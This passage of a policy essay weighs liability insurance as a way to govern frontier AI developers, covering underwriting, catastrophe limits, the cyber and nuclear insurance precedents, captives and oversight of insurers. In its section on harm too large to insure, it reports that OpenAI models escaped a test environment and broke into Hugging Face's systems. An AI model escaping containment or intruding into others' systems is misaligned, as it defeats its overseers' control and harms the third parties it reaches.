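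Under this plan, an insurer would first underwrite a developer, meaning it would decide whether to cover the developer and at what price. It would have few past losses to go on, so it would use what it can observe, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer releases its models. It would charge more when it couldn't tell how risky a developer was, which would give developers a reason to share information. The insurer could hire independent evaluators, who would then answer to a customer that loses money if they are wrong.

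The insurer would keep monitoring the developer after selling the policy, and could require it to fix safety problems to stay covered. Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company rather than one model. A major change would trigger a new assessment and a new price, but ordinary updates would not. Weil's examples of major changes include a new frontier training run and a decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it.

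These proposals depend on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without it. An insurer pays nothing for harm that the developer isn't legally responsible for, so it has no reason to prevent that harm.

Weil argues that competition makes insurers accurate, because an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. This is convincing for frequent harms, but for rare ones the insurer that most underestimates the risk can win the business and keep it. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a £1 billion loss, so that a fair premium is £10 million before expenses. Three insurers estimate the premium at £8 million, £10 million and £12 million, and the developer picks the cheapest. That insurer has an 82 per cent chance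 of going 20 years without a claim and looking well run throughout.

### Harm too large to insure

Weil accepts that the largest possible harms would hardly affect the premium. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any group of insurers could pay. An insurer, too, is judgment-proof once losses exceed its capital.

An invented example shows how much this weakens the incentive. Suppose a policy pays up to £500 million, and the developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £100 billion catastrophe. Better security would reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000. Society's expected loss would fall by £90 million a year, but the insurer's would fall by only £450,000, and a premium discount of that size wouldn't pay for much security.

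One of Weil's answers is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large harms. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stronger containment would reduce the chance of incidents like that and of much worse ones. This seems right for escaping models and stolen weights, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, where there may be no small claims to alert an insurer before the first large one.

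He would also spread the cost of a catastrophe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, if one American nuclear reactor has an accident, the operators of all the others must contribute. A similar rule would give AI developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. Beyond that, the government could share the cost, as it does for terrorism, but a government guarantee can make insurers less careful. CSIS's 2026 report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* therefore favors using public money only after private money runs out. It cites an industry sketch in which private insurance covers about $500 million and an industry fund covers the next tens of billions.

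Weil also suggests that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that nearly happened. In the example above, the developer's risk amounts to £100 million of expected harm a year. If its practices also have a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a near miss, the award would have to be £5 billion for the expected penalty to equal the expected harm. If only half of near misses were discovered, the award would have to be £10 billion. Penalties that large would give the developer a strong incentive to hide near misses, so someone else would need the power to find them.

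Finally, insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and public officials would oversee the risks that premiums don't reflect.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance has already given insurers a chance to make companies more careful with a fast-changing technology. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a 2012 meeting held by the US Department of Homeland Security to help the cyber insurance market grow. The government and many companies expected insurers to collect data on attacks, learn which defences worked, and offer discounts to customers that adopted them.

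The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry instead of its security. They sent long questionnaires and relied on the answers, even though a company could honestly report that it required a second login step after forgetting to turn it on for some old accounts. Since better security did little to reduce the premium, the insurance gave companies little reason to improve.

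Part of the problem was that cyber insurers couldn't predict the next year's attacks well from old data, because victims often kept attacks secret and attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised the insurers, and they raised prices sharply. Many also refused to cover certain catastrophes, such as attacks by foreign states. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, because AI is even harder to assess and insurers competing for new customers will avoid the expense of assessing it properly. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests before harm occurs.

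This is strong evidence against the simple claim that having money at stake makes people careful. Cyber insurers had a lot of money at stake, but they could protect it without finding out which customers were careful, either by charging everyone high enough premiums or by refusing to cover the worst risks.

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can do better. The article first appeared in Lawfare and was republished by the Institute for Law & AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, but he finished the underlying research before he joined.

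He points out that cyber insurers have started to scan customers' systems continuously and require certain defences. AI may also be easier to learn about than some earlier technologies, because insurers can attack a live model to see how it fails, which they would not do to a nuclear reactor. Even a crude premium based on size rises as a company expands, which could slow the race between developers, although a reckless developer would pay the same as a careful one of the same size.

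Trout agrees with the sceptics that insurers sometimes find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than harm. For example, lawyers provided by cyber insurers have occasionally stopped investigators from telling a customer what went wrong, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout wants laws that require more disclosure and make it clearer who is liable.

### Factories and nuclear plants

Older industries offer stronger evidence for insurance. In the 1910s American law made employers clearly liable for injuries at work, and their insurers began sending inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Some of that improvement might have come from better machinery that insurers had no part in, and he gives no comparison with uninsured workplaces. Factory accidents were also frequent, so insurers could soon see which precautions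 worked.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI because its worst accidents are rare. By the 1970s, according to Trout, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report estimated once in every 20,000. The insurers' estimate, which turned out to be roughly right, meant an incident every four years across a hundred reactors, and the government's meant one every 200 years.

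This is probably the best evidence that people with money at stake can judge a rare danger better than public officials. But it is a single comparison, and estimating a risk well doesn't by itself reduce the risk. Serious safety incidents at American plants later fell by more than 90%. Both insurers and a federal regulator inspected and rated the plants during this period, so it's hard to know how much each contributed to the decline.

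A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, provides part of American nuclear insurance. Trout thinks AI developers should form one. If six developers shared losses equally, each would pay a sixth of the cost of a rival's accident, so each would want its rivals to be careful. They might also understand each other's models better than an outside insurer could. But all six would benefit from low standards if these let them release models sooner and most of the harm fell on people the mutual couldn't afford to compensate.

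### What insurers will cover now

Insurers are wary of AI. CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related harm from corporate policies. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

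Specialist AI insurance policies are small. CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and says OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that much to settle one copyright case. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the billions of dollars of cover that the largest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

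Weil expects that legally requiring developers to buy insurance would help, because they have little reason to insure against harm they could never pay for. A requirement would increase demand, but insurers also have to be willing to sell, and developers probably couldn't buy $10 billion of cover if the law required it tomorrow. Weil says that a developer that can't afford the premium for a risky practice should stop the practice, and that this is how the system is meant to work. That answer is reasonable when the price reflects the developer's own conduct, but not when insurers refuse everybody because they can't tell which developers are careful.

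Developers might instead insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks. A captive can meet a formal requirement to carry insurance, but it provides no independent judgment and little money beyond the developer's own. A law mandating insurance would therefore need to specify whether captives count.

Weil's plan already exists on a small scale. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company covers customers for up to $50 million if their AI agents meet a published standard, and outside testers check the agents every quarter. This could work well for ordinary faults in business software, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would insure the development of the most powerful models on similar terms.

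### Who checks the insurer

Weil argues that the government could supervise insurers without knowing much about AI, by setting the minimum cover and applying the usual rules on insurers' ability to pay claims. State regulators already monitor insurers' finances, although CSIS notes that they don't generally direct which risks insurers take on.

For AI, these financial checks would involve technical questions. Suppose an insurer with £300 million sells £100 million policies to ten developers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a full claim this year. If the claims are independent, the chance of four or more, which would bankrupt the insurer, is about two in a million. If a shared flaw would make all ten developers' models fail together, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. An official can't decide whether £300 million is enough without some idea of how similar the models are and how they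 might fail. Setting the minimum cover also requires some idea of how much harm a model could do.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would still have to hire technical experts and pay for proper oversight of private regulators. They suggest that a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. That would save a lot of work in an industry with many companies, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

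Weil's plan also leaves officials the hardest part of the job, which is dealing with the catastrophic risks that premiums don't reflect. He criticizes private auditing because it works only if the government has enough expertise to catch the auditors' mistakes, and the same criticism applies to this part of his own plan. These officials would presumably still earn fixed salaries, and it would still be difficult to reward them for rare successes.

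Supporters and critics of AI insurance agree that officials should help collect reports of AI incidents. A CSIS report proposes a voluntary, anonymous system modelled on the one that pilots use to report near misses, except that reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, paid for the report, but Schwarcz and Wolff also want governments to require reporting, and Trout calls shared incident data critical. Insurers could use the incident reports to set prices. A government could use them to find out what a private regulator had missed, which it would need to know before withholding a vigilant payment or revoking a licence.
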